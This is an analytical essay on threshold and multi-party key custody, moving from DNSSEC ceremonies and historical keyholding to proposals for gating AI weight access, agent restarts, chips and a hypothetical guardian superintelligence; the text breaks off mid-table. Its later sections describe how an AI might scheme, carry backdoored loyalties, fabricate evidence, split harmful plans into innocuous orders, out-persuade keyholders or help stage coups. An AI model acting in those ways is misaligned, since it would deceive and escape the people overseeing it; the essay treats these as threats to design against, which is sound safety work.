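Any three of a site's seven crypto officers can activate the key, so a corrupt appointer would need three vacancies at one site. IANA can force officers who have served more than five years to retire, but only one per scheduled ceremony. Each site usually holds two ceremonies a year, so three forced retirements would take about a year from first to last. If officers resign, IANA replaces them first and postpones retirements, but the criteria don't limit how many resigned officers it can replace per ceremony.

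The rule that IANA must retire the longest-serving officers first protects independent officers better than the cap does, because IANA cannot single out an awkward newcomer. IANA still decides when to retire officers, and it may dismiss one who fails to attend at least one ceremony a year.

IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists every holder since 2010. All seven officers at the Virginia site started in 2022 or later, and three started in 2022 alone, enough to meet the threshold. A corrupt appointer could therefore have captured the officers' part of the ceremony within that year. Appointing compliant officers, unlike drilling deposit boxes, would leave no damage for honest officers to find. Nothing suggests that IANA chose badly, and the three who started in 2022 come from Sweden, the Czech Republic and Sri Lanka.

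The original plan did not say how long holders should serve, and by January 2014 only one of the 21 had been replaced, according to ICANN's *Review of Trusted Community Representation in Root Zone DNSSEC Key Signing Ceremonies* (2014). In that review, ICANN asked whether to introduce term limits. ICANN's *At-Large Review of Trusted Community Representation*, a response from internet users, recorded two views. Either choice carries a risk, because long service gives an attacker years to try to subvert a known holder, while rotation lets whoever appoints the holders choose more of them. The holders of the recovery shares, which protect the root key's backups, still have no term limits, and three of the seven have served since 2010.

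ICANN's *Root Zone Evolution Review Committee (RZERC) Representatives* shows that in 2021 different organisations appointed the members of its committee that reviews changes to the root zone. If seven outside bodies similarly each named one crypto officer per site, rotation would no longer let one organisation choose enough officers to reach the threshold.

### Thirty terms

A risk that looks negligible for one group of keyholders can become serious over many generations. Suppose that a 3-of-5 group serves for ten years and hands over to five new people, and that this happens for 30 terms, or three centuries. If each keyholder has an independent 5% chance of being corrupt during a term, the single-period formula gives a capture risk of 0.116% per term. The chance of at least one capture is then

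1 − (1 − 0.00116)³⁰ ≈ 3.4%.

Adding a 1% chance per term of an event that corrupts all five holders raises the risk per term to 1.115% and the total to about 29%. These inputs are illustrative, so the useful result is how the total changes with them.

| Arrangement | Corruption per keyholder | Shared event | At least one capture in 30 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-5 | 5% | None | 3.4% |
| 3-of-5 | 5% | 1% | 29% |
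| 3-of-5 | 2.5% | 1% | 26% |
| 3-of-5 | 5% | 0.5% | 17% |
| 5-of-9 | 5% | 1% | 26% |
| 3-of-5 | 10% | 1% | 43% |

The shared event matters most in this range. Halving its probability lowers the total risk by nearly twelve percentage points, while halving each keyholder's chance of corruption, or adding four keyholders, lowers it by only about three. The shared event alone gives a risk of 26%, so vetting keyholders cannot bring the total below that. If each keyholder's chance of corruption were about 10.6%, much higher than assumed, independent failures would contribute as much as the shared event, and above that they would contribute more.

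A single appointer is a shared risk of the same kind. If one authority fills all five seats every term, has a 5% chance of being corrupt each term, and appoints only allies when it is, the chance of at least one capture in 30 terms is 79%, even with no other shared event. If five independent bodies, each with the same 5% chance, fill one seat each, a seat is compromised when either its holder or its appointer is corrupt, which has a probability of 9.75%. The chance of at least one capture in 30 terms then falls to 21%. That is still high, but choosing the appointers well matters far more here than choosing the keyholders well.

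All these figures depend on the rates staying constant for 300 years, which is hard to believe of any institution. They also count a capture that lasts one term the same as one that never ends.

### Seven locks in Prague

European churches and guilds long used chests with several locks, each key held by a different officer. A surviving chest does not show whether the officers kept their keys apart.

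A grander version is still in use in St Vitus Cathedral, where the door to the chamber holding the Bohemian crown jewels and the safe inside each have seven locks. Prague Castle's *The Bohemian Crown Jewels* lists the keyholders as the Czech president, the prime minister, the heads of both houses of parliament, the archbishop, the dean of the cathedral chapter and the mayor. All seven must be present to open the chamber, but only the president can decide to display the jewels.

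Czech Daily dates the custom to 1791, when the jewels returned from Vienna. According to WordDisk's *Bohemian Crown Jewels*, they were later taken back to Vienna because of a threat from the Prussian army and returned to Prague in August 1867. The offices holding the keys have changed with the political system, according to the same entry.

Tying keys to offices solves much of the succession problem. When a mayor leaves, the next one gets the key. Voters, parliament, the Pope and the city assembly all help fill the seven posts. Because all seven holders are required, there is a 30% chance of lockout if each is absent 5% of the time, but an exhibition can wait until the prime minister returns. The locks would not stop a new regime, which could redefine the offices or drill the safe.

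The openings also check the contents. At one opening, according to La Prensa Latina's *Czech Republic exhibits coronation jewels for the first time in 5 years*, someone read out a papal act threatening thieves with excommunication, and the seven keyholders then signed a statement that the jewels were intact. Radio Prague's *The Bohemian crown jewels* says public television traditionally broadcasts the ceremony live. A keyholder who helped a thief would have to explain the loss publicly, and the crown is too famous to sell easily.

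### The door of the Holy Sepulchre

The best-known example of inherited custody is the Church of the Holy Sepulchre in Jerusalem. Several Christian denominations share the building and have often fought over it. One Muslim family, the Joudehs, keeps the key, and another, the Nuseibehs, opens and closes the door. *An AP reporter spends the night locked inside Jerusalem's holiest church* (Dell'Orto, 2026) describes one evening's closing. A man from a Muslim family climbed a ladder to reach the upper bolt, then passed the ladder back through a small opening, which a Greek Orthodox priest locked.

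The arrangement's age is much less certain than guidebooks suggest. The fullest official account is Cust's *The Status Quo in the Holy Places* (1929), a report for the British government of Palestine. Readers can compare it with the families' claims in IPS's *And How Muslims Hold the Key to Christ* (2012), with ZENIT's *Historic* (2026) and with an article by the journalist Sara Toth Stub.

| Date | Supposed event | Source |
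|---|---|---|
| 637 | The Nuseibehs receive charge of the door under the caliph Omar | Family tradition, in Stub |
| 1187 | Saladin gives the key to the Joudehs | Adeeb Joudeh, in IPS |
| 1246 | Both families begin their present tasks | ZENIT |
| After 1289 | The Nuseibehs receive the keys alone | Cust |
| 1612 | A decree brings in the second family | Wajeeh Nuseibeh, in IPS |
| 1830s | Ibrahim Pasha, the Egyptian ruler's son, divides the task between the families | Cust |

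*The Keys to the Church of the Holy Sepulchre*, in World Literature Today, gives the most precise date for Saladin's assignment of the keys, 10 February 1187, but this is doubtful because he took the city about eight months later. *Muslim holds ancient key to Jesus tomb site in Jerusalem* (Harash, 2017) reports that historians disagree about the origin of the custody and that the documents go back only to the sixteenth century. Muslim custody of the key is therefore documented for some four or five centuries. The division between two families is certain only from Cust's time, but is probably about a century older.

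Its original purpose may have been revenue rather than security. ZENIT says that Saladin gave the keys to Muslim families who collected an entrance tax from pilgrims. Cust says the aim was to stop the Christian communities from quarrelling over the keys. Both accounts may be right, since a neutral doorkeeper can also collect money.

Leaving the key with neutral families has worked well. Cust recorded disputes over who could dust a door or repair a bench, but knew of none over opening and closing the entrance. The families had no claim to the building, and any church that took the key would have alarmed the others. The families also had state backing, since Ottoman sultans confirmed their custody. A paper by the UN Conciliation Commission for Palestine traces the wider settlement of rights at the holy places, known as the Status Quo, to an Ottoman decree of 1757.

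The state can also overrule the keyholders and the churches they answer to. Wajeeh Nuseibeh told CNEWA, a Catholic aid agency, that he took his orders from the three main churches, "not from the government." But civil authorities ordered the church shut during the Covid-19 pandemic. Daily Sabah's *Israel's wartime holy sites ban violated religious rights, policy* (2026) reports that Israeli police stopped the Latin Patriarch from entering on Palm Sunday in March 2026, during the war with Iran.

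When a key passes by inheritance, there is no appointer to corrupt, but an unwanted keyholder is hard to remove. In 2018 the Palestinian minister for Jerusalem wanted another member of the Joudeh family to take over the key to the Church of the Holy Sepulchre from Adeeb Joudeh, whose family home had ended up with a Jewish settler organisation. Joudeh said he was not to blame and refused, according to Al-Monitor's *Muslim family will not give up keys to iconic Jerusalem church* (2018).

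A corrupt keyholder would have had little to gain. In Cust's day the families received 180 mils, less than a fifth of a Palestine pound, for opening both leaves of the door, and the Nuseibehs took two-thirds. Someone who opened it at night would find about a dozen priests inside and gain no claim to the building. The churches could change the lock the next day, and the family would lose an honour it had held for generations. Their record is therefore weak evidence of how the families would have behaved with a key to something worth a fortune or a country.

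The historical record also favors arrangements that succeeded. People know about the Prague locks and the Jerusalem key because both customs lasted, while a guild chest that its officers quietly emptied is unlikely to be famous. Even at the 79% capture risk calculated for a single appointer, about one group in five would go three centuries without being captured, and looking only at those groups would make the arrangement seem almost perfectly safe.

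### Exceptions that stay

By the time the British governed Palestine, the Status Quo was meant to be provisional. Their mandate provided for a commission to settle the rival claims, but nobody had formed it by 1929, so officials had to preserve existing practice in every respect. ECF's *Cust Report (The Status Quo in the Holy Places, 1929)* says that Israeli authorities still use Cust's description for Christian sites.

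Permanence did some good here because it kept any one church from taking over. In key custody, though, temporary arrangements usually remove a safeguard. Ronin's thieves used a signing permission that should have ended months earlier, and attackers struck Drift within days after it lowered its signing threshold.

Convenience can have the same effect without any emergency. At the Holy Sepulchre, IPS found in 2012 that a third man kept the key for the Joudehs and often acted as doorkeeper at night. CNEWA reports that the two families employ one man to open the doors early most mornings. On those occasions, one employee performs the duties divided between the two families.

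A variation on the 30-term model shows how much the risk of capture rises when an emergency change to the threshold becomes permanent. In each term, there is a 10% chance that an emergency leads a 3-of-5 group to lower its threshold to two. With 5% corruption per keyholder and no shared event, the chance of at least one capture is about 9% if the old threshold is restored at the end of the term, and 38% if it is never restored.

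An exception should therefore expire automatically, and extending it should take as many votes as the original rule required. Otherwise, two keyholders who benefit from a threshold of two can keep it at two. The Jerusalem churches have a small exception with a built-in end. According to The Catholic Sun (2018), a Franciscan temporarily receives the key on Holy Thursday and hands it to Nuseibeh that afternoon to open the door.

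Vacancies can also create pressure for exceptions. A 3-of-5 group with two empty seats needs all three remaining holders, which raises its risk of lockout from 0.12% to 14.3%. Filling the seats is safer than lowering the threshold, though lowering it may seem like the obvious fix. IANA keeps a pool of screened replacements and requires departing officers to serve until their successors take over.

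Even a good succession plan needs some provision for disaster, such as the instructions for absent crypto officers in IANA's *KSK Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025). Keeping such instructions is sensible if each use requires a new decision. It would have been dangerous to leave the officers' keys with staff for ordinary ceremonies after the pandemic just to avoid travel.

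## Where shared authorization is applied to AI systems now

At least one AI developer, Anthropic, requires a second person's approval before an employee can access a model's weights. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model on other computers without the developer's safeguards or monitoring. Most other uses of shared authorization in AI are still only proposals.

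### Five acts a key could govern

An AI system has no single launch switch. The table lists the main acts that a developer could place under shared control.

| Act | Who could approve it | What could enforce the approval | What one insider might still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights | A specially vetted custodian and a second employee | Split keys, an isolated network and a cap on outgoing data | Leak the training methods, or keep a copy from an earlier authorized transfer |
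| Training or modifying the model | The research team and a separate reviewer | Hardware that runs only signed code | Slip poisoned data or a subtle flaw past the reviewer |
| Deploying it | A board inside or outside the company | Access controls on the servers | Misuse a model that the board has already approved |
| Giving it a high-stakes instruction | Two people responsible for the outcome | Software outside the model that blocks the action until both approve | Split the task into steps that each look harmless |
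| Stopping it | Any one operator or an automatic monitor, with several people needed to restart it | Control of the servers or chips | Stop it for no good reason, or keep another copy running |

Copying model weights most needs prior approval, because nobody can recall a stolen copy, just as nobody could recall the weapon designs that A. Q. Khan's network sold. It is also the easiest act for a second person to judge, since requests to move weights off the network are unusual and easy to recognize. Training runs are much harder to review, because someone may have planted examples in the data that make the model misbehave only in rare circumstances, and even the best available screening can miss them. A reviewer could approve such a run in good faith, as Bybit's signers approved their transfer.

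### The SL5 draft

In a 2024 report on securing model weights, the research organisation RAND introduced the term Security Level 5 (SL5) for security that could plausibly defeat a top-priority operation by the world's most capable state hackers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) begins to turn this goal into requirements. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The March 2026 document is a preliminary draft by a non-profit task force that consulted security staff from the leading laboratories, and no company has to follow it.

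The draft builds on NIST's control for dual authorization. Each company would choose which commands need two approvals, with emphasis on operations involving protected models or the keys that encrypt them. For operations on weights, one of the two approvers must be a custodian, vetted at the highest of five levels. Software must enforce the rule, either by splitting a key or by refusing to proceed without both approvals. Two authorized people must also be present in the secure areas at all times, and only people vetted to the custodian level may enter unescorted.

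The custodian requirement matters because a large pool of approvers gives a corrupt employee many possible partners. Suppose ten employees can authorize transfers, and each has the usual illustrative 5% chance of being corrupt. If any two can act together, there is an 8.6% chance that a corrupt pair could authorize a transfer. If two of the ten are custodians and at least one custodian must take part, that chance falls to 3.4%. If better vetting also cuts each custodian's chance of being corrupt to 1%, it falls to about 0.7%.

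Much of the benefit therefore depends on the vetting, and the task force doubts that private companies can do it well enough. A company can interview references and rescreen custodians every 13 months, but it lacks a government's investigative powers. The draft also lets the company's own security chief certify its secure sites. Thiergart and colleagues list the value of such self-certification as an open question.

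In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think security against the strongest states is implausible. They argue that such security would take years of extreme effort and drive away researchers who could not get a security clearance, including many of the Chinese nationals at American AI companies. They would aim instead to stop terrorists and employees who want to release the weights for ideological reasons. A two-person rule is useful on either view, since an employee who wants to publish the weights may well be acting alone.

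Besides approvals, the SL5 draft requires a physical limit on how fast data can leave the isolated network that holds the weights. If the weights took up 2,000 gigabytes and the limit were 10 gigabytes a day (both figures are illustrative), a thief would need 200 days to send them out, even with every password. Larger legitimate transfers would have to travel on encrypted physical media. The limit works only while the weights are much bigger than the model's normal output, and the power to raise it needs to be under shared control too.

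### Anthropic's two-party control

Anthropic described its rule for access to model weights in a May 2025 report on ASL-3, a tier of safeguards for its more capable models. An employee must log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second party's authorization at the time of the request. The permission expires after a limited period, which avoids the standing approvals that thieves exploited at Ronin and Drift.

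Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* says that the company's more than 100 security controls mainly target sophisticated non-state attackers. The ASL-3 standard put "sophisticated insiders" out of scope, defining them as people who have continuing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Two-party control applies to these people and should still make it harder for one of them to act alone. Anthropic stated only the more modest aim of making the compromise of any single user account less likely to expose the weights.

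Outside auditors reviewed an early design of Anthropic's ASL-3 controls and suggested improvements. The company also holds several general security certifications that required audits, and it hires outside specialists to attack its systems. These checks make it more credible that the controls exist, but they are not public evidence that an employee with access could not get around the two-party rule. Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among its remaining work.

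Anthropic has since rewritten the policy behind these standards, and version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the third version requires protection against insiders and recommends that the industry guard against them "up to and including the CEO". That standard is much harder for a two-person rule to meet, because a chief executive can usually dismiss both approvers and could pressure them both at once. An approver whom the company neither employs nor pays would remove much of that shared risk.

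### Approving a deployment

Companies often use a new model internally before they release it, so a rule that covers only public release misses an important period. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) worry that a company's staff could use such a model to gain power unnoticed, or that the model could pursue its own goals. They suggest that companies "could draw inspiration" from dual control of nuclear weapons when they restrict access.

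That suggestion is only one sentence long and does not specify which acts need two people. A company that copied only the number of approvers would omit the US Air Force's requirement that both understand the task.

Stix and colleagues propose a board with the final say over internal deployment, and a policy that gives each group of employees and each AI system only the access it needs. The board could sit outside the company or within a government agency. They would also let agencies veto some decisions in high-stakes cases, which would create a second keyholder the company could not dismiss.

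They also want companies to prevent any employee from running large, unmonitored training jobs on an existing model. Otherwise someone could remove the safeguards from a model that the board had approved.

Anthropic has promised joint approval for some decisions about its models. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company publishes risk reports on its models. If it decides to go ahead partly because a model adds little to existing risk, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. The trust is a separate body, but it appoints some of the directors, so the two approvals are not fully independent. An independent third party must also review the report if the model is highly capable and the company has redacted much of the text. These commitments cover the company's decisions and do not by themselves restrict access to its servers.

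### Restarting an agent after it halts

An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions with little supervision. It is usually better to let one person or an automatic monitor stop an agent, and to require several people to restart it. If stopping it also required several people, a dangerous agent would keep running whenever too few of them were available.

Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, applies signatures to the restart. The software around the agent measures how far its behaviour has drifted from a baseline set at launch. If the drift stays above a limit for a set period, the agent halts and the software cannot restart it or change the baseline by itself. The rest of the procedure involves people:

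1. The software assembles a record of the halt, with the cause, the time, the amount of drift, a unique event number and a hash of the agent's activity up to then.
2. A keyholder decides whether to let the agent resume, refuse permanently, or reset the baseline, and states the reason and scope.
3. The keyholder signs the record and the decision together, so nobody can attach the signature to a different halt.
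4. In the threshold version, at least k different keyholders must sign the same record and decision. The software rejects an event number that someone has already used.

With the threshold set at two, Fernandez tried 2,000 times to pass the check using one keyholder's key, and every attempt failed. The mathematics should guarantee this, so the test mainly confirms that the program counts signatures correctly. It doesn't show whether tired or misled keyholders would refuse a bad restart. Fernandez describes the basic scheme as a way to hold people accountable, not to protect against corrupt keyholders, which is the reason for adding a threshold.

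The automatic halt also depends on how drift is measured. Across six models, the onset of drift varied by a factor of 1.7, and one model did not drift during the test. An agent that carries out a harmful order in its usual manner might never trigger the halt, so people also need a way to stop it themselves.

If any one of five operators can halt an AI agent, and each is independently absent 5% of the time, all five will be absent about once in three million times. But a single corrupt operator could then halt the agent for no good reason. This would be a nuisance for an office assistant, but much more serious for a system that people depended on for their safety.

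### Chips that need permission to run

An instruction to halt works only if the agent's software obeys it. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a hardware control, mainly to reduce smuggling by disabling smuggled AI chips. A chip would need a fresh cryptographic signature at regular intervals and would shut down without one. It could also require authorization to switch from running models to training them, or to connect to a larger group of chips. They do not claim that the control is perfectly secure.

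In their proposal, the signature comes from one authority, such as the company that supplies the chips. They also mention "joint off-switches" as a way for rival states to disable AI projects together. Such a switch could work by splitting the signing key among several states or organisations. With a scheme such as FROST, the chip would only have to check an ordinary signature.

Frequent renewal makes lockout a serious problem. If a 3-of-5 group must renew a chip's permission every week, and each member is independently unavailable 5% of the time, the chance of at least one failed renewal in a year is about 6%. If three governments must all agree, a failure within the year is almost certain. Permissions that last four weeks would give the signers several chances to renew, but withholding signatures could then take up to four weeks to stop a chip.

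The signers' control also depends on who can change the chip's built-in software, or firmware. The SL5 draft would have AI chips accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. This stops intruders from installing their own firmware, but a manufacturer that can sign alone could issue an update that removes the need for the other parties' approval. Changing the firmware should therefore require at least as many approvals as running the chip.

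### Copies, successors and old versions

An AI agent can have several successors running at once, unlike a retiring officer who hands over one key to one successor. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, describe an agent with permission to spend 100 units that produces two improved versions of itself. If each inherits the permission, they can spend 200 units between them, although nobody approved the increase. If one is allowed to read sensitive data and the other is allowed to send messages outside, together they can leak the data, which neither could do alone.

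If an AI system holds one of the k required approvals, a copy of it could supply a second. Several reviewers with different names also add no protection if the agent under review controls them all, as Sky Mavis controlled five of Ronin's signatures.

Zhu and Wang's remedy is a ledger outside the agent's control, which records every version and what it may do.

| Event | What happens to the authorization |
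|---|---|
| A new version replaces the old one | The ledger cancels the old version's permission and activates the new one's in a single step, so both can never act at once |
| One version splits into several | They divide what remains of the original permission |
| Someone revokes a version's permission | Every later version that depends on it loses its permission too |
| Someone restores an old version | It counts as a new version, needs a new decision, and does not regain spent or revoked permissions |

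If the agent had spent 40 of its 100 units before splitting, its two successors would share the remaining 60. Restoring last month's version would not bring back the 40 spent units.

The last rule in the table addresses a weakness in approving a model by its hash. Modifying the model changes its hash, so the old approval no longer matches. But restoring an earlier version also restores its hash, which matches the old approval even if the keyholders have since withdrawn it because they found that version dangerous. The ledger therefore records each version's contents and gives it a new number when it starts.

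A prototype made the expected decision in all 32 test cases that Zhu and Wang defined, under two software arrangements. It does not implement digital signatures or verify who is making a request, so a working system would have to add both.

The ledger also protects only actions that must pass through it, such as a payment a bank will not make without checking the permission. A thief who runs stolen weights on his own computers can ignore the ledger. The chip controls might stop him, but only if every chip he could get had them.

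## Whether keyholders could command a superintelligence safely

Two kinds of design could require a guardian superintelligence to get approval from a threshold number of principals before it acts. In one, hardware outside the AI blocks any act that too few principals have approved. In the other, developers train the AI itself to obey only properly authorized orders. The guardian and both designs are hypothetical, but following one imagined order through each design helps to find the weak points. Suppose the guardian reports that a private laboratory is building a dangerous virus, and asks permission to cut the laboratory's power and network connections. Three of the guardian's five principals must approve.

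### A gate outside the AI

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is the closest thing to a blueprint for such hardware. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes an AI chip in a tamper-proof box with a small supervisor processor that monitors every instruction and data transfer. The supervisor would keep the chip within agreed limits and could prove this to outsiders without revealing what the chip was doing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) calls its proposed uses "rough sketches" and cautions that some may be impractical or undesirable.

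A gate for a guardian could combine such chips with locks on the systems the guardian acts through, which here are the controls of the electricity grid and the network.

| Stage | What should happen | How a faction could subvert it | How the AI could subvert it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The order lists exact commands, limits and an expiry time | Hide a wider power in the technical details | Split a harmful plan into orders that look harmless |
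| Review | The principals examine the evidence | Mislead a third principal | Invent or select the evidence |
| Signing | Three principals sign the same text on separate devices | Bribe or threaten a third principal | Alter what the devices display |
| Checking | The gate verifies the signatures and waits for a fixed period | Get a back door from the gate's manufacturer | Exploit a flaw in the gate's software |
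| Execution | The gate opens the controls for an hour, then closes them | Keep the controls open | Use them for something else, or talk a grid worker into acting without the gate |

The gate should also log why it rejects an order. The software that Fernandez tested gives one error for too few signatures and another for an invalid signature, so an operator can tell an absent keyholder from a possible forger.

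Execution is the hardest stage to secure with hardware. The gate can confirm that three principals signed a set of commands, but a simple processor can't predict everything those commands will do. A processor that could would itself be a powerful AI, and someone would have to control it too.

### An AI that checks its own orders

In the second design, the order and its signatures go straight to the guardian, which refuses to act without three valid approvals. This needs no special chips, and a faithful copy of the AI would follow the same rule. Unlike hardware, the guardian might also notice that a principal is being threatened or has misunderstood the order, and ask her again in private. It might also recognize that several harmless-looking orders add up to a coup.

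A faction would therefore do better to attack the training than the signatures. An employee who could alter the training data might make the guardian secretly loyal to him, so that it followed the threshold rule only until he gave a signal. The guardian might also have goals of its own and behave well only while people were testing it. Stix and colleagues call AI systems that covertly pursue such goals "scheming", and worry that a company could unknowingly use one to automate its research or replace its safety researchers. A guardian that helped to train its successor could pass on either defect.

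A guardian that may ignore approvals it considers coerced decides in practice which approvals count, even if it is loyal. But if it has to accept them, anyone who can threaten three principals can command it.

An institution could use both designs. If there were a 10% chance that the guardian stopped following the rule, and a 10% chance that the gate then failed to contain it, the combined risk would be 1%. But a superintelligence that had stopped following the rule might look for a way past the gate. If it found one 80% of the time, the combined risk would be 8%, and the gate would have cut the risk by only a fifth.

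### What a threshold would add

Neither design has to be perfect to improve on a single principal, whom one bribe, threat or mental breakdown could compromise. Under a 3-of-5 rule, a keyholder trying to usurp control needs two partners, and each person he approaches becomes a potential witness. Suppose each has a 30% chance of reporting him. He then has only a 49% chance of making two approaches without being reported, and each refusal means he must approach someone else.

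A waiting period before a command is carried out gives the principals who did not sign time to alert a court, a parliament or the public. The threshold also makes refusal legitimate, because the rules allow each principal to withhold approval. The Soviet commanders who resolved to ignore the plotters in August 1991, by contrast, had to defy their own minister.

Sharing the keys between countries might also make the guardian less threatening to foreign governments. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage any AI project that could give a rival decisive power, even if the rival kept its AI under control. A guardian whose principals all served one government would invite such sabotage. Principals from rival governments would also be hard to recruit into the same plot, though they might often fail to agree on a legitimate order.

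### Seizing power without accomplices

The case for a threshold is stronger if AI removes other checks on power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that people who seize a state have always needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers and officials, who could refuse. If AI systems could do that work, a small group would no longer need them. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen:

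- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to them.
- Someone could build a secret loyalty into AI systems that an army or a government later adopts.
- A small group could keep for itself AI capabilities, such as hacking or weapons design, far beyond anyone else's.

Scattered refusals by missile crews would do little to stop a nuclear launch, because a launch needs so few people. Coups have needed far more people, and for longer, so refusals have been a greater obstacle to them. If a guardian could carry out a coup alone, the third principal's approval might be the last point at which a person could stop it.

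Davidson and colleagues propose that developers ban their models from helping with coups, both in the rules the models follow and in government contracts. Independent teams would audit models for secret loyalties, and security would have to hold even against a company's senior executives. Several independent bodies would share access to the most powerful capabilities. Governments would buy military AI from more than one supplier and ensure that no single person could direct enough of it to stage a coup.

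A 3-of-5 rule lets any three principals order anything they like. The ban on coups would limit what they could order, even if all five agreed. But a gate cannot detect a coup, so the AI would have to apply the ban, and in a disputed succession it would have to judge which side was the lawful government.

The argument is a forecast that depends on how completely AI can replace people. If a coup still needed several thousand technicians, or if the government had AI systems of similar strength, much of the old protection would remain. A commenter on the LessWrong page for *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that a usurper would have to trust his AI systems to seize power and could not easily use people to control them at the same time. This gives a cautious usurper a selfish reason not to try. If a reckless one tried anyway, the AI could end up in power instead of the few people who started the coup.

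### Why a guardian is harder to lock than a bomb

A bomb does nothing until someone arms it, so its lock can stay closed for decades. A guardian would have to watch for threats and respond to them constantly. If each approval took a principal ten minutes, 20 a day would take more than three hours, and a thousand would take about a week of nonstop reading. The principals would therefore have to approve standing mandates, such as permission to block any cyberattack on a hospital.

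*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) applies voting theory to the control of AI. It argues that each use of a system needs separate authorization because people often repurpose AI. The people affected could set minimum requirements for each use. A guardian's mandates could similarly specify a purpose, permitted tools and an expiry date. But the guardian would decide for itself many times a day whether a case fell within a mandate, and the principals could check only a sample of those decisions.

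Nuclear weapons that disable themselves after too many wrong codes are a poor model for a guardian. If the only guardian did the same, an attacker could remove everyone's protection by deliberately entering wrong codes. Unlike a bomb, a guardian could also be copied, and a copy running on chips without a gate might obey whoever ran it, or nobody. Present AI security standards try to reduce this danger by protecting model weights.

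The greatest difference may be that a guardian, unlike a warhead, could supply the information its principals rely on when deciding whether to use it. It might detect a threat, explain it, recommend a response and report on how well the response worked. Bybit's signers approved a theft because they all relied on the same false display, and the principals could be misled in the same way if they all relied on the guardian. They could check some threats themselves, for example by sending inspectors to a suspect laboratory before cutting its power, but a threat that only a superintelligence could understand would be much harder to check.

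### Persuading the keyholders

The guardian might not need to falsify anything if it could argue well enough. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which 6,923 people held text conversations with an AI system or a human persuader. In three of them, participants rated a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. Elite debaters, who had chosen the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation, moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did. AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Most of the debaters then spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them review their past conversations, see what the AI would have written in their place and practise against it. AI still moved opinions 4.1 points more than they did.

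The fourth experiment gave each participant a £1 bonus and a chance to donate some of it to charity. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

AI seems to have won by supplying more information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to the debaters' speed and message length, it made about 12, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart.

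These results do not show how often trained keyholders would approve an improper order. The participants were online volunteers talking to a stranger, the stakes were low, and nobody told them whether the stranger was an AI. Keyholders would know they were dealing with an AI and would expect to answer for the result. They could also check its claims and consult one another. Shifting someone's opinion of a policy by a few points is also much easier than getting them to betray a duty.

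Other differences favour the guardian, which would be far more capable than the models in the study and might talk to the same principals for years. It is unclear how much it could gain by tailoring its arguments to each of them, because *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports conflicting findings on personalized messages. In the experiments, AI's advantage was 7.0 points among less informed participants and 5.4 among better informed ones, so knowing the subject would probably help the principals only a little. Because of these differences, the study does not provide a failure rate for keyholders, but it is a good reason not to rely on expertise or coaching alone.

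A threshold protects against persuasion only if the guardian usually fails to persuade a given principal. The table assumes the guardian has the same independent chance of persuading each one.

| Chance of persuading each principal | One keyholder | 3-of-5 | 4-of-5 | 5-of-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 16% | 3% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 19% | 3% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 74% | 33% |

If the guardian has a better than 50% chance of persuading each keyholder, a 3-of-5 group is easier to win over than a single keyholder, because the guardian can fail to persuade two people and still get the votes it needs. Raising the threshold helps but makes lockout more likely. Lowering the chance of persuasion is better, for example by limiting the length and speed of the guardian's messages and having independent staff check its claims before anyone votes.

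Waiting might also help. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the policy experiments again after five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They took no measurements in between, so nobody knows how much a week's delay would help, and keyholders facing a dangerous virus may not have even a week.

### Who may change the rule

Every threshold depends on a list of whose keys count, and whoever can edit the list can take control of the guardian. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a scheme in which a chip would accept new rules only if enough stakeholders, named in advance, had approved them. Different kinds of update could need different approvers, and an update could change the rules for accepting later updates. If three principals could amend the rule by an ordinary vote, they could lower the threshold to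 one. Amending the rule should therefore be at least as hard as the most restricted act it governs. The same threshold should cover the gate's firmware, the training of successors and the appointment of principals, since each is another way to change who is in control.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares two ways for states to share this power. Named states could each have a veto, or an update could need k of n votes. Under the voting rule, a state needs n − k + 1 votes to block an update alone (the paper gives n − k, which is one too few). If seven of ten votes are enough to pass an update, it needs four. If a state has fewer, the others could pass a rule that slows down the chips it relies on, so the paper predicts that major states will insist on a veto.

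Vetoes protect each state from the others but could make a bad rule almost permanent. If each of five states independently rejects a sensible amendment 20% of the time, the amendment passes 33% of the time when all five must agree and 74% of the time when four are enough. The paper also notes that power over a single state might be desirable as a check on concentrated power.

Cryptography cannot determine who belongs on the first list of keyholders. A treaty or a constitution would have to settle that, and the guardian's developers would have to install the list honestly.

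### Stopping, acting and amending

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) suggests that shutting down some AI systems might require every member of an oversight committee to agree, while any one member could shut down other systems. A guardian with five principals could have different thresholds for different types of decision.

| Decision | Possible threshold | What happens without enough approvals | Danger of that default |
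|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the guardian | Any two | It keeps running | It may go on doing harm |
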